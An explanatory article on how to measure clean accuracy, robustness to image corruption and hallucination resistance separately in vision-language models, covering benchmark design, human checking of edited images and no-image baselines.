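# Measuring clean accuracy, robustness and hallucination resistance separately in vision-language models

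## What clean accuracy, robustness and hallucination resistance mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts, read numbers from scanned forms and describe surroundings to blind users. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They most often report clean accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly on unaltered images.

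Clean accuracy does not measure how well a model performs when images get worse. A model may answer correctly about a clear image but incorrectly when the same image is slightly blurred, which is a failure of robustness. It may also hallucinate, describing something the image does not show. Some researchers treat accuracy, robustness and hallucination resistance as separate properties that each need their own score. Others expect robustness, and perhaps low hallucination, to follow more or less automatically from competence.

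### One image and one question

In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen counter with a mug next to a kettle. Asked "What stands next to the kettle?", a VLM correctly answers "a mug". If the photograph is slightly blurred, any person would still see a mug, but the model answers "a bowl". If a grey square covers the mug in the original sharp photograph, nobody could tell what stands there, and the right response is to say so. The model instead answers "a toaster", although there is no toaster in the photograph.

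Real models fail in both ways. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine VLMs on MMBench, a broad test of visual question answering. Glass blur, which makes an image look as if it were seen through frosted glass, lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average at its mildest setting. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a chart with the label "Academic Funding", which the model described and reasoned about correctly. When they blurred only that label until it was unreadable and asked about the blurred region, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart, and expressed no doubt.

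Both teams used blur, but for different purposes. A mild blur over the whole picture is meant as an evidence-preserving change, which leaves enough visible for a person to answer and so keeps the correct answer the same. Blurring one label until nobody can read it, or infer it from the rest of the chart, is an evidence-removing change, so the correct response becomes saying that the label is unreadable.

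### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs have a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each patch and converts it into a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer, a type of neural network, then updates each patch's vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of white ceramic can carry some information about the handle next to it. These updated vectors are the visual tokens.

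The connector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and often compresses them. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each 2 by 2 block of visual features into a single token. With 16-pixel patches, a 448 by 448 pixel picture gives 784 patches, and merging them 2 by 2 leaves 196 tokens. A mug 64 pixels across would fill about four of those tokens.

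The language model receives the visual tokens together with the words of the question and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, put this as a product of probabilities:

$$p(w_o \mid w_V, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_{<t},\, w_V,\, w_T)$$

Here $w_o$ is the whole reply of $L$ tokens. Each new token depends on the visual tokens $w_V$, the question text $w_T$ and the tokens the model has already written, $w_{<t}$.

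The formula gives a probability for every possible next word whether or not the visual tokens carry useful information. When a grey square covers the mug, the question still mentions a kettle, and kettles often appear in ordinary text with mugs, cups and toasters. A model's language prior is what it expects the answer to be from the text alone. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a picture without a fork that was captioned "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". A model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, while a model given only the picture did not rank it among its top guesses. A VLM produces "I cannot tell" the same way as any other answer, so it will write those words only if its training has made them likely enough in that situation.

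### How graders turn replies into scores

A benchmark item consists of an image, a question, a reference answer and a rule for comparing the model's reply with that answer. Three formats are common.

In multiple choice, the model picks from a list of options. Its reply may be "B", or "(B) a mug", or a paragraph that arrives at B in the last line, so a small program called an answer extractor reduces the reply to one option. Saxena and colleagues write the extractor as $g$ and define clean accuracy over $N$ items as

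$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(\mathcal{M}(I_i, Q_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{M}(I_i, Q_i)$ is the model's reply to image $I_i$ and question $Q_i$, $y_i$ is the correct option, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Blind guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 10% with ten.

Yes/no questions are simpler to grade but easier to guess. A model that always replies "yes" gets half of them right if the set has equal numbers of each answer. Graders also still have to choose how to extract the model's answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), an audit of a widely used yes/no test, distinguishes several ways to do this, including having the model write a sentence and then searching it for "yes" or "no".

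Free-form answers come closest to ordinary use, but they are hard to score with fixed rules because "a mug" and "a white coffee cup" may both be right. Researchers often have a second language model judge the replies. Oamen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. On questions with a false or unanswerable premise, a reply earned 1 if it resisted the premise, 0.5 if it hedged, and 0 if it accepted the premise or made something up. Because GPT-4o had also drafted their reasoning questions, they checked its grading of those questions against a judge from another company. Fu and colleagues note that fixed-format tests score only the final answer and miss the reasoning behind it, while language-model judges can score inaccurately.

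The answer format also determines whether a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the options for the kitchen photograph are mug, bowl, jar and vase, and the grey square covers the mug. If a model replies "I cannot tell", an ordinary answer extractor will mark it wrong because the reply matches none of the options. A designer who wants to observe abstention has to include it as an option or accept free-text answers.

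### What each property requires

Robustness means keeping correct answers when the input changes in ways that preserve the evidence for them. Researchers call any deliberate change to the input a perturbation, and reserve corruption for naturally occurring kinds, such as blur, noise and compression. A model that wrongly answers "a bowl" both before and after a picture is blurred is consistent but not robust. Usage in the literature varies on whether robustness requires correct answers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses one measure for average accuracy on corrupted pictures and another for how often the prediction stays the same, right or wrong.

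A hallucination is a claim about the image that the image does not support, and hallucination resistance means not making such claims. A model can do this by answering correctly, by abstaining, or by rejecting a false premise. For example, a model rejects a false premise if it is asked the colour of a toaster that isn't in the image and says there is no toaster.

These definitions overlap. If a model answers "a bowl" when shown a slightly blurred mug, it has lost a correct answer and also made an unsupported claim, so one reply can count against it on two tests. The three properties are still distinct, as two extreme models show. A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates, but its clean accuracy is zero and it has no correct answers for a robustness test to track. A model that ignores the picture and answers "a mug" whenever a question mentions a kettle gets the clean item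 right and keeps its answer under blur. It gives the same answer when the grey square covers the mug, and there the answer is an unsupported claim, even though it happens to be true. Nobody would deploy either model, and the examples show only that a model can, in principle, do well on one property and badly on another. Whether this happens in the models people use is an empirical question.

### From accuracy scores to joint tests

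For some time, researchers evaluated vision models only on accuracy. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) trace this history from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which image classifiers competed from 2010, to later tests for VLMs such as MMBench and MMMU. They argue that high scores on ageing benchmarks often hid basic weaknesses.

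One such weakness appeared in image captioning. In 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues described a caption that said a woman was sitting on a bench, though the photograph had no bench. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure that compares captions with human-written ones, while another caption that didn't mention a bench scored only 0.54. The researchers called such errors object hallucination and proposed CHAIR, which counts the objects in a caption that are not in the picture.

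A year later Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures. Clean error had fallen from 43.5% for AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 competition, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted pictures. But the drop in classifiers' accuracy from clean to corrupted pictures had hardly shrunk. Either side of the present dispute could cite that result, depending on whether it defined robustness as accuracy on corrupted pictures or as the size of the drop.

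*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested VLMs of the kind now in use for hallucination, which neither earlier study did. Its benchmark, POPE, replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

By 2025 researchers were testing the same models for several properties. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested basic visual skills alongside corruptions and changes of background, and found VLMs fairly robust to many common corruptions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, examined the probabilities a model assigns to each answer option. They found that corrupting an image can leave the model's answer unchanged but greatly reduce the probability assigned to it.

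The 2026 tests also assess whether models choose to answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports accuracy, abstention and confidence side by side for models that handle sound as well as images and text. Oamen and colleagues scored description, reasoning and behaviour under uncertainty on the same set of scientific figures. *RoSci* (2026) uses scientific questions with wrong or missing information, and the model may have to answer, ask for clarification or reject the question.

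### Three scores or one

On the separation view, a buyer can't infer enough about robustness or hallucination resistance from a good clean score, so each needs its own test. *BRUCE* (2026), a corruption benchmark for scientific questions, reports that clean performance does not always carry over to corrupted images. *TraceAV-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models that process audio and video, and found that a model's accuracy on ordinary questions about a video was almost uncorrelated with its resistance to hallucination on the same video. The properties can also move in opposite directions. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step raised its clean accuracy from 90% to 96% but cut its abstention under the heaviest corruption from 81% to 51%.

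On the competence view, robustness and low hallucination mostly follow from being good at the task. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues this for robustness, defined as giving the same output to equivalent inputs, though it tested text tasks with reworded or noisy prompts, not images. In a training study, *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), training a model for perceptual robustness also raised its score on the hallucination benchmark POPE by 2.88 points. This modest gain ties hallucination to robustness more directly than it ties either to clean accuracy. The captioning models of 2018 also loosely fit the competence view, since those with better caption scores generally hallucinated less, with exceptions.

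The competence view holds if clean accuracy predicts the other two scores so well that measuring them adds little. The separation view holds if models with about the same clean accuracy differ on robustness or hallucination by enough to change which model somebody would choose. Both could be right in different cases, for example if robustness follows competence on tasks that models have nearly mastered while hallucination does not. Hallucination may also combine several distinct problems. Across 11 VLMs, *VTK-Bench* (2026) found that one source of it, which the paper calls text modality bias, shrank substantially in larger models, while language priors remained the main cause of failure.

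Testing each property separately is expensive. Saxena and colleagues ran each model 135 times over each of two datasets, and Oamen and colleagues needed more than 600 hours of human annotation for 250 figures. If the competence view is right, a hospital or an insurer can skip most of this testing and buy the model with the best clean score, but doing so is dangerous if the view is wrong. Oamen and colleagues graded descriptions of intact figures by GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since replaced by newer versions, and the two scored within 1.4 points of each other out of 100, with GPT-5.2 ahead. When content was unreadable, GPT-5.2 made something up in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%.

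Which failure matters most depends on the application. An office that processes scanned invoices sees smudged totals every day, and a made-up total is worse than a blank because nobody goes back to check it. A medical model has to handle slightly noisy scans without reporting findings in regions the scan does not show. Fog and rain are routine in driving, where Li and colleagues warn that misreading the surroundings could lead to wrong decisions. A driving model that misses a pedestrian in light fog is useless, even if it rarely invents one. A model that abstains whenever it rains lightly is not much better, because the car still has to act.

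## Deciding the correct response before changing an image

A benchmark designer who alters an image has to decide what a good response would be before any model sees it, because the original answer may no longer be correct. Giving the same answer before and after the change is a success if the evidence for that answer is still visible, but a failure if the change has hidden or replaced the evidence. Consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer before and after a change, does not distinguish between these cases.

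### Three kinds of change

A designer who plans to ask "What stands next to the kettle?" can change the earlier kitchen photograph in at least three ways.

| Change to the photograph | Kind of change | Correct response | The reply "a mug" is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur over the whole picture | Evidence-preserving | Keep the answer | Correct |
| Grey square over the mug | Evidence-removing | Abstain | An unsupported claim |
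| Glass jar painted in where the mug stood | Evidence-replacing | Change the answer to "a glass jar" | False |

How a change affects the correct answer depends on the question as well as the picture. The grey square removes the evidence for what stands next to the kettle, but the picture still shows what colour the kettle is. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) tested models by deleting objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should have stayed the same. For example, they removed a person from a beach scene when the question was about the colour of the surfboard. In a second set of images, they deleted one of the objects that a question asked the model to count, so the correct answer fell by one.

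The three question-answering models they tested, all older than today's VLMs, changed between 6.5% and 17.9% of their answers when an irrelevant object was removed. When one of the counted objects was removed, 78% to 81% of answers to the counting questions failed to fall by one. Counting was already hard for these models, which got at most half of the original counting questions right, but the irrelevant deletions alone would have made two of the three look quite reliable.

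Hiding an object is also different from deleting it. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) removed objects from 500 photographs, filled the gaps with plausible background, and asked questions such as "Is there an apple?" before and after. The edited picture shows a table without an apple, so the correct answer is now "no" and the change is evidence-replacing. If a black square had covered the apple instead, the picture would have supported neither "yes" nor "no". A model's "stubbornness" score rises when it repeats its answer about the removed apple, and its "indecision" score rises when it changes its answer about an object that was not removed.

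The three kinds can be written compactly with a device from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They imagine a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, in practice a group of people, that gives every picture its true label, or the symbol $\bot$ if nobody could label it. For VLMs the oracle needs the question $q$ too. If $x$ is an answerable original and $x'$ the changed picture, then

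$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{evidence-preserving:}\quad & \mathcal{O}(x',q)=\mathcal{O}(x,q)\\
\text{evidence-removing:}\quad & \mathcal{O}(x',q)=\bot\\
\text{evidence-replacing:}\quad & \mathcal{O}(x',q)\notin\{\mathcal{O}(x,q),\bot\}
\end{aligned}
$$

No model appears in these definitions, so a designer can settle the correct response without running one.

### What very simple responders would score

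Suppose a test has 100 questions of the form "Is there a mug in the image?", and the object is present in half of the images. The designer then blurs every image slightly and asks the questions again. The table gives the scores of four invented responders. The last one never looks at the image and says "yes" to common objects and "no" to rare ones. Of the 50 objects that are present, 35 are common, compared with 15 of the 50 that are absent.

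| Responder | Clean accuracy | Consistency under blur | Absent objects it claims to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Always says "no" | 50% | 100% | 0 of 50 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0 of 50 |
| Ignores the image, says "yes" to common objects | 70% | 100% | 15 of 50 |

The last column counts only invented objects. The responder that always says "no" also denies 50 objects that are there, and a stricter count would include those denials as false claims.

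A responder that always says "yes" and one that always says "no" get the same accuracy and consistency, although the first reports every absent object as present and the second reports none. The responder that ignores the image is more accurate than both. Like the extreme models described earlier, these responders illustrate differences that scores can miss and are not meant to describe how real models behave.

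Evidence-replacing changes expose all four. If the designer replaces the object in each of the 50 "yes" pictures with something else, the right answer to the same question becomes "no". A responder that ignores the picture gives the same answer before and after the swap, so it gets at most one of the two pictures right. It scores zero if the designer gives credit only for getting both right.

The same method works when a change removes evidence, so that the model should answer before the change and abstain after it. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a score of this type, called dual accuracy, from the multiple-choice benchmark MM-UPD. A model must answer the solvable question and abstain on its unsolvable partner. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses 1,404 generated pairs of physics videos in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine. Its score also requires both replies,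 and the best of 16 VLMs reached 0.292. A test without pairs can still mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The part of UNK-VQA used in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) has 4,539 answerable questions and 5,293 unanswerable ones, so a model that always abstains gets 46% of all the questions wrong.

### Hiding or swapping the object in question

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied how much real models' answers depend on the picture in *Seeing without Looking*. They tested seven open models: Qwen3-VL in three sizes (4B, 8B and 32B, where B means billion parameters), Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Molmo-7B. Most of the work used 300 questions from POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is in the image.

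Lan and colleagues first tested five of the models by randomly deleting visual tokens just before they reached the language model. With three quarters of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens may be redundant, a coarse impression may be enough for POPE, or the models may be answering from language. The vision encoder has also already spread information between patches by this stage, so the remaining tokens may still contain information about a mug after the tokens for it are deleted.

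They then blacked out three quarters of each picture, which lowered accuracy on POPE from 94–98% to 76–81%. They considered this a small drop for so much damage. But half of the questions ask about objects that were never there, and "no" stays correct for those however much of the picture is black. In a version of the test with a third answer option, Qwen3-VL-8B still got 96% of the absent-object questions right at this level of damage, but only 58% of the present-object ones. When the whole picture was black, it and most of the other models said "no" to nearly everything and so scored about 50%. "No" is arguably the right answer to any question about whether a completely black picture contains an object, but the scoring still used the answers for the original photographs.

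The more informative experiments changed only the object in question. For questions with the answer "yes", a detection model found the object and a segmentation model traced its outline. Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object's pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had Google's Gemini 3 replace it with an unrelated object. For the swap, 117 questions passed automatic filtering and manual checks. The table gives the share of "yes" replies.

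| Model | Original | Object masked | Object boxed out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

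After a swap, every "yes" is wrong unless the edit failed, but models still output "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. This is the paper's strongest result because the correct response is clear.

The masked and boxed columns are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to boxed-out objects more often than any other model, yet it stopped answering "yes" in about two thirds of the swapped pictures, more than most other models. It seems to treat a hidden object as present unless the picture shows something else in its place. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" less often than Qwen3-VL-8B when the object was boxed out, but nearly twice as often after a swap. A single score for resistance to missing evidence would not distinguish these two patterns. The rates also vary by benchmark. On MME, a broader test, boxing out the object cut the "yes" rate from 0.74–0.85 to 0.20–0.45.

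Lan and colleagues also looked behind the answers. At the first word of the reply they computed a decision margin,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model leans towards "yes". The mean margin was 4.56 on original pictures, 2.20 with the object masked, 1.14 with it boxed out and 1.05 after a swap. These are averages, and the paper does not tie them to a particular model. A margin of 4.56 means that "yes" is about 96 times as probable as "no", while a margin of 1.05 means about three times. So the change did register, but often not strongly enough to alter the reply. Sui and colleagues saw the same pattern with corrupted images.

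Lan and colleagues offered the "unknown" option only for damage to the whole picture, with mixed results. When they mixed each picture with 75% random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, while Molmo-7B chose it for 16% and the other four for 3% or less. When they blacked out three quarters of the picture, no model chose it for more than 9%.

Ordinary accuracy counts abstentions as errors, which lowered the scores of the two models that abstained. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 15% with the option to abstain and 60% without it. The lower score is fair only if the noisy pictures were still readable. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 72% right under the same noise when it had to answer "yes" or "no", well above what a constant answer would score, so at least some of the evidence had survived and some of Qwen's abstentions may have been too cautious. Nobody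 had established which pictures a person could still read, so the experiment cannot show which abstentions were correct.

Two further experiments are less convincing. When the researchers asked for a list of likely objects, the median rank of the queried object among all possible first tokens fell from 85 to 458 after a swap. A list can begin with many different objects, so the low starting rank is weak evidence for their interpretation that models barely represent the queried one. They also found that visual tokens from different parts of a picture become more alike in the deeper layers of the encoder. They suggest this might explain the unchanged answers, but they did not test whether it causes them.

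### What an unchanged answer proves

Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy overstates how far models rely on fine visual detail. The swaps support this more than the masked and boxed pictures do, because some of those pictures still contain evidence of the object. A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove, at the end of a player's arm, looks like a baseball glove. If people can infer the object from its outline, the mask was an evidence-preserving change and "yes" is the correct answer. Boxing out the object removes the outline but leaves the player and the pitch, so a "yes" may be anything from a fair inference to a guess. Models said "yes" less often to boxes than to masks, as one would expect if outlines and nearby surroundings provide evidence.

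The models could also answer only "yes" or "no" about the covered object, so they had no correct reply when the evidence really was gone. Human answers to the same pictures would have helped in interpreting the results. If 84% of people also say "yes" to the boxed-out objects, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers are not unusual. Lan and colleagues checked the swapped pictures by hand but report no human answers for the masked and boxed ones.

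Swapped pictures have a different weakness because editing leaves traces. Moon and colleagues found leftover shadows and fragments after automatic removal, and point out that a cat's tail left in the picture lets both people and models infer that a cat was there. Agarwal and colleagues' software distorted pictures when it removed large objects, so they removed only objects that filled less than 10% of the image. Even a clean swap produces an odd scene. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* that tests with pictures that contradict expectations rely on the unverified assumption that models can handle such pictures at all.

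Some researchers avoid editing images. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) uses videos that show the scene but happen not to show the answer. Fang and colleagues used ordinary photographs with a caption to complete, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for a picture in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. They selected cases where a model gave a wrong word from the text alone and kept it after seeing the photograph. In those cases, four models recognised that the correct item (here, soccer) was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time, but they rejected the misleading alternative in follow-up questions only 16% to 30% of the time.

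So a model can register the evidence and still give the answer that the words suggest. Similarly, Pramono and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations could often detect whether a video's outcome was knowable, even though the models rarely abstained when it wasn't. If a model's answer wrongly stays the same after the image changes, the answer did not follow the evidence, but the model may still have detected it. In an example from *VTK-Bench*, a model describes a drone with eight propellers as having four. The model may have miscounted, relied on a false description in the question, or answered from what drones usually look like.

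### When robust classifiers ignore what matters

Image classification researchers met this problem before VLMs were common. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) explains that classifiers can err by being too sensitive to changes that do not matter or too invariant to changes that do. It presents pictures with visibly different content, constructed so that an ImageNet classifier gives them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a classifier to withstand small pixel changes can make excessive invariance worse.

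Tramèr and colleagues used small edits to turn handwritten digits into other digits, for example a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and kept the edits that people agreed had changed the digit. In one set of edited digits, an ordinary classifier gave the same label as people 51% of the time, while five classifiers built to be robust did so only 8% to 27% of the time.

Another classifier was mathematically proven to stay at least 87% accurate under any pixel change up to a certain size. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand within that limit, its answers matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that such small changes never alter the correct answer. A robustness benchmark for VLMs has the same flaw if it rewards unchanged answers without checking that the correct answer stayed the same. These classifiers were small and trained against worst-case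 pixel changes, so the results do not show that training a VLM on blurred or noisy pictures has the same effect.

The size of a change to an image doesn't determine whether the correct response changes. Tramèr and colleagues show two edits of a goldfinch photograph that are equally large when measured pixel by pixel. One adds random noise that people can't see, and the other turns the bird into a pineapple. They also prove that a distance measure that always places pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could correctly label any new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

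### Having people check the changed pictures

People therefore have to decide whether the evidence has survived, and the designer's judgement alone is not enough. When the researcher who edited digits by hand had to stay within a tighter limit, other people saw a different digit in only 26% of the edited images.

Agarwal and colleagues showed three people about 4,960 edited pictures, each with its question and original answer, and asked whether the answer was still right. All three agreed that it was in 91% of cases. The pictures were chosen from an analysis of where the models were inconsistent, which suggests that most of the changed answers were model errors rather than the result of spoiled pictures. Still, showing people the old answer encourages them to accept it. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label digits from scratch and counted a label as changed only if at least 70% agreed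 on the same new one. Half of each person's set was unedited digits, included to check the labellers, who agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100 of them.

The designer of a VLM benchmark should show people the changed picture and the question, without the original picture or its answer, and let them reply "can't tell". The picture should be no sharper than the one the model receives. If most people give the original answer, the change preserved the evidence. If most can't tell, it removed the evidence, and if most agree on a new answer, it replaced the evidence. If people split, the designer should drop the question or report it separately. When an object is covered, it also helps to ask people for their best guess after they say whether they can tell, because inferring that the object is a mug from the kettle next to it is different from seeing its handle.

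The designer has to decide the correct responses before running any model, or they may be tempted to count whatever the models did as correct. They can check a sample of pictures for each type and strength of change, rather than every picture, to see where people always agree and where they don't. A sample is probably enough for a slightly darkened photograph of a bus, but a blurred page of small print needs checking question by question.

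## Measuring clean accuracy that depends on the image

A model can answer a question about an unaltered image correctly by reading the image, by inferring the answer from the text, or by guessing. Clean accuracy counts all three as successes. A benchmark designer can measure how much of the score depends on the images by asking the same questions again without them. The share the model still answers correctly is its no-image accuracy, and clean accuracy minus no-image accuracy is its visual gain.

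### How a model answers without the image

The simplest way to answer without the image is to rely on the language prior, as when a model that never received the kitchen photograph answers "a mug" from general knowledge. *MMGist* (2026) distinguishes such knowledge from answer leakage, where the wording of a question or its options leaves only one plausible answer. *MMGist* sampled eight answers to each question without the image. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers college-level subjects.

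Answer options carry cues of their own. If three options are kitchen objects and the fourth is a bicycle, a model can rule out the bicycle without seeing the photograph. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, checks for such cues by keeping the image and the options but removing the question. The position of an option can also be a cue. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice volume task with a fixed layout. On other tasks in the same test, withholding the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points.

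A model can sometimes answer without the image by using patterns that run through a whole dataset. If the question writers mostly ask about pneumonia when the X-ray shows it, "yes" is likely to be correct. The model may also have memorised answers because the test questions leaked into its training data, which is known as contamination. Outside researchers can't easily tell these two explanations apart. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's no-image accuracy on two medical benchmarks, and either explanation could account for this.

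Training may do little to discourage any of this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measure what images add with the conditional mutual information

$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

Here $H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given only the question $Q$, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the image $V$ as well. They prove that the best model that ignores images has a training loss exactly $H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$ higher than the best model that uses them. If most training questions can be answered from their text alone, this difference is close to zero and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. The proof compares ideal models, so it shows that the usual objective permits answering without the image, but not how often real training produces this behaviour.

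### Why the other two scores suffer

Blurring an image cannot hurt an answer that the model got from the text alone. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, 60 from the text and 20 from the images, and a blur ruins half of the answers it gets from images. Its accuracy falls by 10 points. On a second benchmark of 100 questions, it also gets 80 right, but 20 from the text and 60 from the images, so the same blur lowers its accuracy by 30 points. The model looks three times as robust on the first benchmark, even though the blur ruins half of its image-based answers on both.

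Saxena and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B on MMBench and on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options per question. The worst of 133 image changes lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points on MMBench but only 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. Averaged over all the changes, its accuracy fell by about 1.9 points on MMBench and rose by about half a point on MMMU-Pro. Probably few of its correct answers on MMMU-Pro depended on the images, so it had little accuracy to lose when they were damaged. The damage is unlikely to have helped the model read the images. Saxena and colleagues adjust for this with a relative corruption error, which divides each drop in accuracy by the visual gain.

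Hallucination scores are also less reliable when a model says "a mug" out of habit and a mug happens to be there, because the unsupported claim counts as a correct description. Abstention tests can also contain cues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* trained simple classifiers to identify unanswerable questions from the question text alone. On one part of MM-UPD, the benchmark scored by dual accuracy, the classifier ranked every unanswerable question above every answerable one, because the benchmark's designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using stock phrasing. In a table-reading test, marks left by masking identified the unanswerable items just as completely. A model could learn to abstain correctly on either test without checking whether the evidence was there.

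### Running the questions twice

The designer runs each question with and without its image, keeping the model, prompt and settings the same, and sorts the questions into four groups. Each letter stands for one group's share of all questions.

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the image** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Wrong with the image** | $c$ | $d$ |

Clean accuracy is $a+b$ and no-image accuracy is $a+c$, so visual gain is $b-c$.

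On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B had a clean accuracy of 88.4% and a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it got 40.2% right without images. On MMMU-Pro, it had a clean accuracy of 31.5% and a gain of 7.1 points, so it got 24.4% right without images.

Average accuracies with and without the image determine only the difference $b - c$, so the gains of 48.2 points on MMBench and 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro are not necessarily the shares of questions that need the image. On MMBench, $c$ cannot exceed the 11.6% of questions that the model got wrong with the image, so $b$ lies between 48.2% and 59.8%. On MMMU-Pro, $c$ could be as high as 24.4%, so $b$ could be anywhere from 7.1% to 31.5%. If $b$ were 31.5%, the model would answer no question correctly both with and without the image.

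Even $b$ is not the share of questions that need the image. The model can answer the questions in group $a$ from text alone, but may well have used the image when it had one. It fails the questions in group $d$ with or without the image, and many of those may need the image too. On MMMU-Pro, $d$ is at least 44% of the test. On the same questions, Qwen3-VL-30B gained 17.0 points and Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1, so the gain depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

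The average gain from adding images was 11.9 points across nine models on MMMU-Pro, against 46.7 on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a sign that MMMU-Pro lets models rely on language priors, but this explanation is incomplete. Qwen3-VL-4B did worse without images on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, and its gain on MMMU-Pro was small largely because it also did badly with images.

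### Allowing for guesses

Both no-image scores include lucky guesses, and luck counts for more when there are fewer options. If a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest, its accuracy is $s+(1-s)/k$. Solving for $s$ gives the usual chance correction:

$$s=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

For Qwen3-VL-4B without images, this correction gives 16% on MMMU-Pro and about 20% on MMBench, assuming every MMBench question has four options. So the model got roughly as much help from the text alone on both benchmarks. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, and the formula counts part of that success as knowledge.

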